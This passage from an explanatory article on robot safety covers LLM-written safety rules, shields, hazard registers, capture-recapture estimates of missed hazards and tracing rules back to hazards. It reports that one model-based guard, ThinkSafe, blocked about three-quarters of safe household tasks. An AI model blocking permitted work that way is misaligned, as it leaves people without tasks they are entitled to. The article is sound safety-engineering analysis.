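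In laboratory tests on a real four-legged robot, CORE handled 13 of 15 unsafe tasks. Most of its errors across the safe and unsafe tasks came from failing to recognise an object or putting a limit in the wrong place. A stockroom robot could similarly have the right rule about an exit but apply it a metre away from the exit.

### Formulas that a person checks

A site could also have people write the rules and use a model only to translate them. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. A designer states a constraint in English. A model replaces the places and objects with placeholders, translates the rest of the sentence into temporal logic, and puts the names back from a fixed vocabulary. The designer then checks the formula. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one.

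After approval, an automaton tests each action before the robot takes it. If the action would break a rule, a model explains the problem in English and the planner tries again, so one bad action doesn't cause the whole plan to be rejected. In one example, a robot on its way to the bathroom receives two explanations before it finds the permitted route, through the bedroom and then the living room.

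An approved formula can include restrictions that no camera would reveal, such as a ban on using the cupboard with the broken latch. But the person approving it has to understand temporal logic, which most parents and stockroom supervisors don't. Yang and colleagues hope that untrained users will eventually be able to settle what a rule means by answering questions about it. Their guarantee also assumes that the software always has correct information about the state of each object. The simulator supplied this information in their tests, but a robot in a real kitchen would have to find out for itself whether the latch had closed.

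A person writing the rule can make the doorway mistake too. One of the constraints in these tests is "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." The robot can obey this by leaving the fridge open until the last step of its task, which would only warm some milk. But if the same rule were applied to the cupboard under the sink, the robot could leave the drain cleaner within the toddler's reach while it worked elsewhere.

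### Deadlines counted in steps

*RoboSafe* (2025) presents a guard whose rules do have deadlines. At the start of a task, a vision-language model reads the instruction and writes up to three types of rule about order:

- **Prerequisite:** take the fork out of the microwave before turning it on.
- **Obligation:** after turning on the stove, turn it off within a set number of steps.
- **Adjacency:** do the second action immediately after the first, with nothing in between.

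If the robot is about to break one of these rules, the guard inserts the missing action and then lets the robot return to its task. For example, suppose a robot is told to turn on the stove and then slice an apple. If the stove has a two-step limit, the guard would have the robot turn it off within two steps. The guard also writes short code checks for hazards in the immediate scene, such as whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer.

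A two-step limit is better than none, but a step is a single action, which could last four seconds or ten minutes. The model also bases the number of steps on the wording of the instruction, and nobody has worked out how long the pan can safely stay on the heat.

*RoboSafe* tested the guard on three robot planners in a simulated home and compared it with AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules written by people, and ThinkSafe, which uses a model to judge each action. The figures below are averages over the three planners.

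| Guard | Dangerous instructions carried out | Long tasks planned safely | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 10.0% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 9.3% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 6.0% | 24.1% |
| *RoboSafe* | 4.8% | 36.7% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many dangerous instructions as *RoboSafe*, but it also prevented three-quarters of the safe tasks, so a family would probably soon switch it off. Long tasks, in which safety depends on doing things in the right order, were by far the hardest. *RoboSafe* more than tripled the share of these tasks with a safe plan, but almost two-thirds still had none. The RoboGuard team also found that rules about time were among those its model was likely to miss.

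The test didn't include rules written for a specific site, so the poor result for hand-written rules doesn't show how well site rules would work. AgentSpec's rules were fixed in advance, while *RoboSafe* began with eight examples from the same benchmark as the test. Rules written for one kitchen after a hazard analysis would draw on more information than either system had.

### Shields computed before the robot starts

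The checks described so far examine an action or plan after a model proposes it. Rodríguez and Sánchez do most of the computation before the model proposes anything. Their software computes a shield from a fixed set of temporal-logic rules. The shield is a small program that sits between the model and the robot's motors. It lets permitted commands through and replaces the others.

To compute a shield, the software treats the robot's surroundings as an opponent in a game. At each step, the opponent can make the floor slippery or steepen the slope, within limits the designer sets. A shield exists only if the robot has a permitted response to everything the opponent could do. If no shield exists, the designer finds out before the robot is switched on.

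Suppose the stockroom supervisor writes two rules: never stop in the forklift lane, and always stop when a person is within a metre. Each is reasonable, but the robot can't obey both if somebody steps out in front of it while it's crossing the lane. Trying to compute a shield would reveal this conflict in advance. If a system writes its rules on the spot, the conflict might not appear until the robot is in the lane. The rule in row S-04 avoids the conflict by adding "unless someone is in the way".

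Rodríguez and Sánchez tested shields on four versions of a simulated four-legged robot, with 120 scenarios for each. Spoken-style commands from a human operator led to 495 rule violations without a shield and none with one. Each check took about a tenth of a millisecond. The method should prevent all violations as long as the rules and the model of the surroundings are correct. They have not yet tested it on a physical robot, where noisy sensors could make that model wrong.

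However, the designer has to decide beforehand which facts the shield will take into account. In this version, the shield can classify the ground only as flat, rocky, slippery or soft. A stockroom shield would respond to the forklift only if the designer had included a signal for it. This is manageable for hazards already in the register but doesn't help with unlisted ones, where the camera-based systems have the advantage. Shields also don't fix rules that lack deadlines. One of the example rules requires the robot to slow down "eventually" after moving fast.

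### When the model's answer is already old

A correct limit is of little use if it comes after the robot has passed the hazard. In two of CORE's 60 simulated trials, which included safe and unsafe tasks, the model missed the hazard at the critical moment and identified it correctly in a later image, after the robot had gone too far.

CORE's model took 4.1 seconds on average to analyse an image, long enough for a robot moving at half a metre per second to travel about two metres. A smaller version of the model took 2.2 seconds, but its accuracy on unsafe regions fell from 85% to 67%. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues take the delay into account when they calculate that at least 90% of journeys should be safe. The calculation relies on detection rates from 100 images taken in their own test settings, so it may not hold in another warehouse.

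A designer can also allow for the delay by widening the robot's safety margin as the model's last answer gets older. Suppose the robot keeps 10 centimetres away from a box and 60 from a person. The model has just reported that the thing in the aisle is a box. If t is the number of seconds since the camera took the picture, the margin in centimetres could be

60 − 50 × e^(−t/2).

This gives 10 centimetres at first, 30 after one second, 42 after two and 53 after four. A new picture of a box brings the margin down again, while a report of a person sets it to 60 immediately. All these figures are invented, but they show the scheme's drawback. The clock has to start when the camera takes the picture, because someone could walk into the aisle while the model is processing it. With a model as slow as CORE's, every answer would arrive about four seconds after the picture was taken, so the margin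 would never drop below 53 centimetres. The robot would keep almost as far from a box as from a person, and it would stop in a narrow aisle.

If the model answered in half a second, the margin could fall to 21 centimetres, and the robot could get past most boxes. The faster model would still have to be accurate, because if it mistook a crouching storekeeper for a box, the robot would keep its smallest margin right after the mistake and move further away only as the answer got older.

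## Judging whether hazards have been missed

Formulas, shields and safety margins protect people only from hazards that a person or a model has already identified. It is much harder to tell whether any hazards have been missed. The completeness of an analysis or a rule set is the share of a site's real hazards that it covers. Calculating it would take a full list of those hazards, which would make the analysis unnecessary. Dogramadzi and colleagues add that nobody can set limits on how long a robot will operate or what it will encounter, so no method can formally guarantee that it finds every hazard.

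British law requires less, as they explain it. A manufacturer or employer that has left a risk in place can defend itself by showing that the harm wasn't foreseeable, that further measures weren't reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside its responsibility. The stockroom's owner therefore needs to search well enough to find the foreseeable hazards.

### What a grid and a score can show

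In a structured analysis, analysts work through a defined grid, such as every guideword applied to every robot action, and a reviewer can look for blank cells to check that they considered every combination. This partly meets Taylor's (1981) request, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, that analysts know which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate.

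But an analyst can fill in a cell and still miss an accident that belongs in it, because the usual methods cover only types of hazard and, as Dogramadzi and colleagues point out, rely on engineers' knowledge to identify specific instances. The grid may also omit some causes of accidents. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that HAZOP and other tools from the same period rest on assumptions about those causes that are no longer complete. Her own method, STPA, is also incomplete when its diagram leaves somebody out.

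A learned rule set is scored on sampled situations, and the best generated constitution scored 84.3%. That score doesn't show which hazards in the example kitchen the rules cover, and there are no blank cells to show a reviewer what is missing. The score is even less useful for a site unlike those in the sample. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), safety tests for robots still mostly take place in simulated households, so the stockroom's supervisor has less relevant test evidence than the parents.

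Scores also depend heavily on the test. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 planned tasks for a simulated robot and completed 65.8% of them, but only 24.8% without triggering a safety risk. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), the later GPT-5.2 had a risk rate of 9.0% on robot safety tests. The models and measures differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but someone who saw only one of them when choosing a robot could be badly misled.

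### How many hazards people miss

Human analyses are far from complete too. In *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, Carter and Smith (2006) examined method statements, the documents in which contractors set out how they will do a job safely, from three British projects. They estimated that the statements identified at most 89.9% of the hazards on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway work with general construction. At most 6.7% of the statements identified every hazard they should have. These figures are based on current knowledge, so a hazard that nobody in the industry knew about would not have counted as missed.

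People on the job may notice even fewer hazards. *Energy Based Hazard Recognition* (Harper-Slade, 2024) describes an American study, with 4,800 worker-hours of observation across 12 construction trades, in which workers identified at most 45% of the hazards around them.

These figures depend on a reference list of hazards, which a new site doesn't have. Another approach is to have two teams analyse the same system separately and compare their lists. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) makes this comparison under unusually good conditions. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with the same vehicle-mounted equipment, so both worked from the same requirements and safety standard. They also spent almost the same time on the early safety work, 344 and 350 hours.

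Halfway through, the contractors had listed 64 different hazards between them, and only 22 were on both lists. One contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation. By the end, 35 of 46 hazards were on both lists. The contractors gave 23 of those 35 the same severity rating. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between the designs explained most of the disagreements.

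In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues compared two hazard analysis methods at a London service for patients who take the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Each method had its own team of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One team spent two hours on SWIFT, a structured form of brainstorming with "what if" questions, and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis and found 72. Only 17 of the 61 SWIFT risks had a full match on the other team's list, and 11 had a partial match. The second team rated 12 of its risks as both severe and worth pursuing, and none of those had a full match on the SWIFT list.

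Both teams also failed to mention hygiene or the safe handling of sharps, even though the clinic takes blood samples. They largely overlooked communication with family doctors, where earlier investigations had found serious risks. Potts and colleagues trace this to the diagram both teams used, which covered only the steps under the clinic's own control. A stockroom diagram that stopped at the loading door would have the same effect.

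More experience doesn't always help analysts find hazards. In one of the 1985 experiments by the Finnish researcher J. Suokas, summarised by Caseley and colleagues, the most experienced analyst found the fewest. HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. The *STPA Handbook*, which comes from STPA's developers, reports that in every comparison made, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many others. Even if that is right, the comparisons don't show how many hazards STPA still misses.

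### Estimating what both analysts missed

The overlap between two lists of hazards can give a rough estimate of how many hazards are on neither list. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, tag and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch have tags.

Suppose the supervisor and an outside engineer inspect the stockroom separately. The supervisor lists 24 hazards, the engineer lists 20, and 16 are on both lists. The engineer found two-thirds of the hazards on the supervisor's list. If the engineer also found two-thirds of all the hazards in the stockroom, there are 30 in total.

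With small numbers, it is better to use a version of the calculation that reduces bias, known as Chapman's formula. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ hazards and share m, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

Here that is 25 × 21 / 17 − 1, or 29.9. The two of them have found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different hazards, so they have probably missed about two. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which uses the formula to estimate unreported cases of disease, also gives a 95% margin of error:

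±1.96 × √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))].

For the stockroom this comes to 3.5, so the total could be anything from the 28 already found to about 33.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide whether to inspect a document again for defects, and it also has a short history of use with hazards. Potts and colleagues applied Chapman's formula to the clinic's lists, and Caseley and colleagues applied a simpler version, n₁ × n₂ / m, to the contractors' lists.

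| Comparison | First list | Second list | Shared | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence project, halfway, with optional features | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Defence project, halfway, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| Defence project, end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| Warfarin clinic, partial matches counted as half | 61 | 72 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 |

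The clinic's estimate implies that about 80 risks were on neither list. The defence figures show how unstable these estimates can be. The estimated total fell from 68 to 47, even leaving out the optional features that the customer dropped before the end. Some of the fall may reflect real progress, but a different auditor also did the matching the second time, and matching takes judgement. For instance, one contractor listed "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications.

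The estimate also relies on only two lists. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. If hazards behave like software defects, the supervisor should treat 30 as a likely minimum.

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If the supervisor checked only the racking and the engineer only the wiring, they would share few hazards and the estimate would be too high. If they both noticed the same obvious hazards, it would be too low. Neither assumption can be tested directly, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes for registers of deaths at work. Caseley and colleagues give the example of one team that lists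 30 hazards and a second that lists 20, all of which the first team also listed. The estimate is 30, which could mean that the first team found everything or that the second found only the easy hazards.

### Two runs of the same model

Now suppose the supervisor replaces both people with a language model and runs it twice on the same description of the stockroom. The figures below are invented.

| | Two people | Two runs of one model |
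|---|---|---|
| First list | 24 | 24 |
| Second list | 20 | 20 |
| Shared | 16 | 19 |
| Found in total | 28 | 25 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 25 |
| Margin of error | ±3.5 | ±1.1 |

The model found three fewer hazards than the two people did. Its result still looks better, because it has apparently found every hazard and the margin of error is smaller.

Suppose the stockroom has 40 hazards, but the model can recognise only 25 of them from the description. The other 15 depend on facts that the description leaves out, such as the forklift's worn brakes, so no run will find them. If the two runs independently find 24 and 20 of the 25 recognisable hazards, they should share about 24 × 20 / 25, or 19. They would share just as many if the stockroom had only those 25 hazards, so the formula estimates how many hazards this model can find from this description. Running the model ten more times would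 only make that estimate more precise.

No published study appears to have measured how much the hazard lists from two runs of one model overlap, but there is good evidence that even different models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

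Comparing hazard lists from models that differ more may help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the outputs of 38 models and found that pairs shared fewer failures when they appeared to generate text more differently. For the stockroom, comparing the model's list with the forklift driver's would probably be better, because the driver knows about the brakes. Low overlap between those two lists would be a good reason to keep looking, but high overlap between two runs of one model should not be taken as a sign that few hazards were missed.

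### Hazards that appear during a task

Some hazards don't exist yet when the analysis takes place. In the American study that Harper-Slade describes, 20% of hazards went unnoticed because work is often unpredictable. A robot can also create or uncover a hazard partway through its task.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can handle this in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. GPT-4o first drew up safety principles and looked for risks in ordinary household tasks. The researchers then added objects to create more risks, such as a bottle of oil on a stove. In one scenario, the robot has to put an apple on a plate, but it can't see that the plate is stained until it opens the cupboard.

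Each risk comes with a condition and a time for checking it. About a quarter of the conditions are precautions the robot has to take before a risky step, such as wiping the plate before putting the apple on it. The rest apply afterwards, such as turning the stove off after use. A test that checked only the final state would pass a robot that wiped the plate too late.

The models received three kinds of reminder: a general instruction to consider hazards, an instruction to list the risks before planning, and the exact safety conditions.

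| Model | Reminder | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | Precautions taken in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | List the risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | Exact conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | List the risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exact conditions | 66.2% | 58.8% | 100.0% |

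With the general reminder, both models did much better at conditions that apply after a step than at precautions, meeting 81.5% and 90.5% of the former. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can infer from its record of actions that it needs to turn off the stove, whereas precautions depend more on visual input.

The results with exact conditions are encouraging for anyone who keeps a hazard register. These models mostly failed to detect hazards, but they usually dealt with a hazard once they were given a description of it. A specific site rule may therefore achieve far more than a general one, although this test gave the models exactly the conditions that the benchmark would check.

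The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may detect more hazards. The benchmark has two gaps that a better model wouldn't close. Nothing in the simulation changes unless the robot changes it, so the benchmark doesn't cover hazards such as a toddler walking in. GPT-4o also helped to write the list of risks, so the test may leave out types of hazard that GPT-4o tends to miss.

### Hazards the robot has not perceived

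A formula written from the robot's map can't protect someone from an object that isn't on the map. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how much perception matters by adding hazards to simulated kitchens, such as a phone in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 52.5% of the hazards from images alone, and 92.5% when given a written description of the visible objects and their condition. When it had to plan the robot's actions, it dealt with only 33.1% of the hazards from images and 60.1% with the description. The team ran this model on only 100 examples to save money.

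*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) has a robot explore a simulated home for up to 20 steps and report the hazards it finds. GPT-5.5 found 31.2% of the hazards, the highest share for any model without special training, and only 30.4% of its reports were correct. It spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, so it saw little of the room. A person who did a sample of the same inspections found 98% of the hazards.

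The models were especially poor at finding things dangerous to children, such as a kitchen knife on a television stand. GPT-5.5 found 14.8% of these and the best untrained model found 17.7%. Combining the models' lists might therefore help less than the parents would expect.

These hazards were also easier to see than many real ones. Yao and colleagues generated 3,042 candidate hazards, and GPT-5.5 checked pictures of each from ten angles. They kept only the 580 that it rated clearly visible and convincing. The human score of 98% is also for these hazards, so a person would probably do worse in a real kitchen, where drain cleaner can be hidden behind a cupboard door.

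### Facts that no photograph shows

Better cameras would still miss some hazards. Suppose the toddler is allergic to peanuts and a valve on the gas hob leaks slightly when the knob is at "off". The camera would show a healthy child and a hob that is turned off. The parents could mention the allergy if asked, but they may not know about the leak, which a gas engineer would have to test for.

Professionals can also miss hazards. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that had analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. A consultant who reviewed the results pointed out that the teams had left out important failures, including failures in checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight.

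A language model could help here because it can write a good list of questions without knowing the answers. For the kitchen, the questions might cover allergies, medicines, recent repairs, faulty appliances and visiting children. The answers would go into the register, and some would become site rules, such as "only give the child food from her own shelf".

### Dangers that a small team has never met

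Conversely, people at the site may never have heard of a danger that is well known elsewhere. Suppose a kind of accident happens to one household in 50,000 each year. If a parent hears about every serious accident in 200 households for 20 years, that covers 4,000 household-years, so they have only about an 8% chance of hearing of a case. Hospitals that serve a million households would treat about 20 cases a year. A model that drew on those hospitals' records could list the danger even if nobody in the family would have thought of it.

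Shebl and colleagues found a gap of this kind even among experts. They compared the teams' lists with three years of reports from the hospitals' incident database. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the failure staff reported most often, which neither team had listed.

Records have gaps too, because they contain only reported incidents, and 22 in three years is not many. Injury records from before household robots were common will also contain little about what goes wrong with such robots. If a toddler climbed on a parked robot to reach the hob, those records might list only a child with burned hands.

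A site can use its records to test either a hazard register or a set of learned rules. The stockroom supervisor could set aside the last two years of accident and near-miss reports, have the analysts or the model work without them, and then count how many of the incidents the register or rules cover. On this test, the hospital teams covered 13 of 22 incidents. The forklift driver will remember some of the incidents, which would make a human analysis look better than it is. One family would have too few incidents for the count to mean much, but a supplier with robots in several hundred homes could combine the records from all of them.

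## Linking each rule to the hazard it answers

To count how many past incidents a set of rules covers, someone has to decide which rule would have prevented which incident. This is easy with five rules, but with 300 it takes weeks unless whoever wrote each rule noted the reason for it. Engineers use the term "traceability" for the ability to follow a rule back to its recorded reason.

### Following a link in both directions

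Row K-08 of the kitchen register covers the pan of boiling water. It links the hazard to a measure (the arm cannot lift more than 1.5 kg), the measure to a test with a full pan of cold water, and the test to evidence that the arm passed. The evidence should include the date, the tester's name and the robot's software version. Without this evidence, the family has no record that the measure ever worked.

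A parent can also follow a link backward, from rule to hazard, when a rule is annoying. The rule "take nothing off the hob" stops the robot from moving even a cold, empty frying pan. The link to K-08 shows that the rule is meant to prevent scalds, so an exception for cold pans might be safe. Without the link, the parent would have to guess whether the rule was about scalds, fire or scratched enamel.

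The register rows so far have a column for the check but none for its result. *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Hazard Record* (O'Sullivan, 2021) lists what Ireland's rail regulator expects, including the safety requirements that follow from each measure and references to the test procedures and reports. The regulator also expects the record to name the person, organisation or workshop that identified each hazard. In the kitchen register, that entry might be "grandfather, after tripping over the gate".

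### What engineers record, and what they keep

Large projects need to link each rule to its hazard because many organisations share the hazards. Crossrail's *Project Wide Hazard Record Process* (2023) covered all the design and delivery contracts for the central section of a new London railway, along with its trains and depot. The record listed each hazard with its origin, its control measures and the organisation that had to manage it.

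Britain's rail regulator, ORR, also wants the record to include the assumptions behind the analysis, which are easy to forget. For example, the weight limit in K-08 is based on the assumption that a pan holding enough boiling water to cause a serious scald weighs more than 1.5 kg, which stops being true if the family buys a smaller pan. Once a change is in service, the operator takes over the record, much as the parents would take over the register from the robot's installer. RSSB's companion guide for the industry, *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, is due for review in late 2026 after an update to the underlying regulation, so some details may change.

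*SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), part of the Ministry of Defence's ASEMS safety guidance, calls for each measure to have a named owner, because a single hazard often has several measures of different kinds. K-08 would then list the installer as owner of the weight limit and a parent as owner of the rule. Reports from the log also have to separate measures already in place from those only planned.

A hazard stays open until someone confirms that all its measures are complete. If the latch on the cupboard under the sink is broken, K-07 stays open no matter how good the rule about cleaning products is. ASEMS's guide *Hazard Log* suggests a status field to distinguish new entries, entries awaiting confirmation, and entries where the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

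When a hazard no longer matters, projects keep it in the log but close it, marking it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and giving the reason. When the toddler is nine, her parents could close K-09, the hazard of her climbing on the parked robot to reach the hob. If a two-year-old cousin comes to stay, they can reopen it with the measures and test results still attached. Under ASEMS, projects should also keep a dated journal of entries, and keep the whole log after they end. A textbook chapter, also called *The Hazard Log*, recommends keeping even hazards that analysts don't consider credible.

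ASEMS warns that if a register's first entries are vague, the need to document every change makes them hard to reorganise later. Australia's rail regulator, ONRSR (2025), reports that risk registers often go without review or updates, so a hand-kept register can have the right columns but contain links that nobody has checked for years. ONRSR also asks operators to explain why they rejected a measure, rather than just write "not possible".

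### Software that stores the links

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that stores an STPA analysis as Python code instead of in a spreadsheet, where someone can leave a cell empty or delete a row that other rows refer to. Each hazard is an object with three parts: the system, the unsafe condition and a list of the losses it could cause. Unsafe control actions and the scenarios that explain them both link to hazards.

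The links can extend into the controlled system's own software. In one example, a program stops with an error if a component doesn't list at least one safety responsibility from the analysis. A robot's developer could similarly prevent a site rule from loading without a hazard number, though someone in a hurry could still type in any number.

Even a small analysis produces many links. By Raeisdanaei and colleagues' count, a system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios, so they use GPT-4o for part of the work. People write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model receives these, with the diagram as an image, and proposes unsafe control actions and scenarios, each linked to a hazard. It can also suggest missing links between pairs of existing entries. An engineer reviews its output.

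The first test used an aircraft braking system from the *STPA Handbook*. Reviewers judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of 50 scenarios (98%) to be correct and useful. But 22 of those 49 scenarios were linked to hazards in the handbook that came from other systems. One was about a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. As Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out, a scenario doesn't have to involve a particular command, but this one doesn't help anyone analyse aircraft brakes. Rejecting all 22 would reduce the scenario score to 27 of 50, or 54%.

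For the second test, the model decided whether to link 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five other handbook examples. It found every link in the handbook (100% recall). Accuracy ranged from 75% to 100%, and precision, the share of suggested links that were in the handbook, from 50% to 100%. These percentages imply that the model disagreed with the handbook on nine pairs, each time by adding a link. In the military aviation example, it linked all 21 pairs, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same.

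Some of the extra links look right. In the radiation therapy example, the handbook doesn't connect the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient with physical injury to a patient or non-patient, and it probably should. But the handbook is public, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training. Newer models may do better or worse.

The tests didn't cover links between rules and hazards. If a model makes the same kind of mistake there, false links will be worse than missing ones, because they make uncovered hazards look covered and nobody investigates. When a link is missing, someone wastes ten minutes investigating a hazard that is already covered. An engineer who uses such a tool should spend most of the review time on the links it suggests for hazards that have no other measure.

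### How a learned rule loses its source

Learned rules start out well documented. When Sermanet and colleagues' models write a rule from a photograph, the software has the original picture, the added danger, the robot's job and the instruction the rule is meant to forbid. The table below uses invented entries to follow the earlier rule about the hob, and assumes that the developer keeps only the text of the rules after each stage.

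| Stage | What happens to the rule | What happens to the link |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | A model writes "never leave a lit hob unattended" | Leads to a photograph with an added pot of boiling water |
| Merging | It replaces "deal with fire hazards promptly" | The replaced rule's photograph, of a tea towel near a flame, drops out |
| Summary by theme, if used instead of merging | A model turns it and two other rules into "take care with heat" | Leads only to the heading "fire safety" |
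| Amendment | It gains "unless someone elsewhere is in immediate danger" | The imagined fall that prompted the exception drops out |

Even when the link is first made, it points to a hazard that a model imagined. Someone still has to match the pot in the picture to row K-08, or decide that the kitchen has no such hazard.

Merging causes the first real loss. To produce the list of 128 rules described earlier, the software rejected about 11 overlapping candidates for every rule it kept. A rejected rule may have covered something that the kept one doesn't. Here, a robot could stand beside the hob, obey the kept rule and drop a tea towel on the flame. Irish rail projects that keep a separate list of proposed hazards leave duplicates on it, each with its own number, origin and date, and a note that it is a duplicate. A merging program could keep the same kind of record for each rejected rule and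 add that rule's sources to the one it kept.

A summary by theme is harder to trace to the original rules, because the model reads the whole list and writes new lines. In the published summary, each line replaced two or three rules on average. A developer could ask the model to cite the original rule numbers after each line, but a person would have to check a sample of these citations.

When Sermanet and colleagues amend a rule, they turn each imagined counterexample into a test question and save it in their benchmark, so a developer could add the question's number to the amended rule. They also report that rules become more alike as they are repeatedly amended. Several rules may then seem to address the same hazard, and nobody can tell from the wording which one was written for it.

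Keeping the old versions would help. The New Jersey Department of Transportation's *State Safety Oversight (SSO) Program Standard* requires rail hazard logs to allow corrections without changing the original record. For a constitution, this would mean a permanent number for each rule, a list of the rules and pictures it came from, and a new version after each amendment. This is ordinary version control and would take very little effort compared with generating the rules.

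Sermanet and colleagues suggest a different check, which guards against tampering. The robot would compute a hash code, a short fingerprint of the constitution's text, and compare it with that of the official version on a trusted server. This would confirm which rules the robot has, but not why it has them. If nobody kept the sources, a model could later suggest a hazard for each rule. Even sensible suggestions would be guesses about the rule's purpose, and the register should label them as guesses.

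### Citing a rule and citing a hazard

The checker in Sermanet and colleagues' tests can refer to the constitution. In one example, the instruction was to leave the kitchen unattended with the stove on. The model's response was that this would break the rules because a lit stove is a fire hazard. The response also included a proposal to turn the stove off first and a citation of entry 2, which is about identifying and addressing potential hazards.

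Citing an entry helpfully links a decision to a rule, although the cited entry may not have produced the answer. It doesn't link the rule to a hazard. Entry 2 would apply to a stove, a frayed cable or a candle, and the citation doesn't show which danger the rule was meant to prevent or whether this kitchen has it.

A live demonstration showed why the second link matters. The checker correctly flagged using a knife on a hand, under a rule against harming living things. It also flagged cutting a banana, because it classified the banana as a fragile item under entry 35. Without a link from that entry to a hazard, a reviewer can only debate whether a banana is fragile. If entry 35 had been linked to "broken glass cuts someone", the reviewer could have seen at once that bananas were outside its purpose and narrowed the rule to glass and china.

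### Records for rules that last a few seconds

RoboGuard generates new formulas whenever the robot's map changes, so by the time anyone investigates an accident, the formula that applied is gone. Suppose the robot puts a box inside the emergency exit's floor markings at 10:42, and the stockroom supervisor later finds it. To reconstruct the robot's decision, the supervisor or the robot's supplier would need the items below, which are shown with invented entries.

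| What to store | Entry for 10:42 | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| General rules and their version | Version 3, including "don't block exits" | Whether a relevant rule existed |
| Robot description | Commands "go to", "pick up" and "put down" | Whether a formula could forbid the action |
| Model version and settings | Name, release date, randomness off | Which model to retest |
| Full prompt | Rules, description and map as the model received them | Whether anything was missing or cut off |
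| World model | Both exit_zone and loading_door present | Whether the robot had detected the exit |
| Reasoning and formula | "Keep the emergency exit clear": G ¬put_down(loading_door) | Whether the model translated the rule correctly |
| Plan | Go to exit_zone, put down box | What the robot intended to do |
| Verdict | Allowed | Whether the check worked as designed |

The model had put the wrong door in the formula, but the map and the check were both correct. If the supervisor had seen only the plan and the verdict, they might have blamed the camera and paid for a new one.

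The reasoning is worth storing even when the formula looks correct, because a reader can compare the two and spot differences. In Ravichandran and colleagues' doorway example, the model's written reasoning is that the robot must leave immediately, but its formula sets no deadline. In the office-building tests, producing the reasoning added about 330 tokens (short pieces of text) to a check that otherwise used 4,000.

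Saving only the inputs and regenerating the formula later is risky, because the provider may have withdrawn the model by then and repeated runs can differ even with randomness switched off. The storage needed is small. At roughly four characters per token, one RoboGuard check in those tests takes about 17 kilobytes, so a check every ten seconds over an eight-hour shift would take about 50 megabytes.

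Camera images take up far more space than the world model, and in a kitchen they would record the family. But the world model contains only what the robot detected. If the robot missed the toddler, the stored map will show an empty floor, and only an image could reveal that she was there. A family might reasonably keep images for a day or two, and longer only after an incident or near miss.

These records still link a decision to a general rule but not to the register. A supplier could add that link by attaching hazard numbers to places on the map. Any formula about exit_zone would then carry the reference S-03. If a formula referred to a place with no number, the supervisor could ask whether the register is missing a hazard.

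### A trace table for the kitchen

Suppose the parents have fitted a new latch and replaced two rules, "take nothing off the hob" and "wait at the dock when idle", with a single rule about staying away from the hob. They have also kept a rule from a generated constitution. All the entries below are invented except the wording of R3, which is adapted from a rule that Sermanet and colleagues' system generated.

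| Rule | Origin | Hazard | Other measures | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
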